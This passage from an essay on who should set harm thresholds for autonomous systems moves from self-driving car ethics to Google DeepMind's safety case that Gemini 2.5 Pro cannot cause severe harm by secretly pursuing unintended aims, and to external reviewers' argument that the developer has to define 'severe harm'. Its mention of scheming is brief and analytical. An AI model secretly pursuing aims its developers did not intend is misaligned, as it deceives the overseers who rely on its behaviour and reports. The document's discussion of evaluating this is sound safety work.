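All of these methods leave some decisions to people, and many of the researchers behind them say that engineers shouldn't make those decisions alone. Censi and colleagues want nations to set the rules and priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate. In a book on self-driving cars, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom to save. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, calls that conclusion hard to accept.

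Geisslinger and colleagues want a consensus among all road users, but they also call user choice an important requirement. These aims can conflict, since research the group cites shows that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others. If each owner could choose the weights, cyclists and pedestrians would bear much of the risk without having a say.

Leaving the decision to society also gives a developer no guidance in the meantime. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims the company didn't intend. The safety case didn't define "severe harm". In another paper, the company described it as incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and said that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide whether a particular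 harm is severe.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), external reviewers argued that without a consensus in society on what counts as severe harm, the developer has to state the scale of harm its safety case covers, because nobody can review a claim about an undefined property. For their own review, they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

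The company is right that it has no special authority to decide which harms matter most, but the reviewers have the better argument about whether it should publish a definition. A developer can state a working definition without claiming the final word, and people can then object to it. If it states none, each reader will supply a different one, and readers may think they agree about the model's safety when they have different disasters in mind. The reviewers' definition is also open to challenge, since it gives a range for deaths instead of a single threshold.

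Designers of machines with ranked tiers could likewise publish their classification, along with the simulated cases in which another defensible label would change the machine's choice. A regulator or parliament could then settle specific questions, such as whether a car should hit a cyclist to avoid cutting off a hospital's power. Such questions are easier to debate in public than the value of *w*_E or the coefficients in a harm formula.
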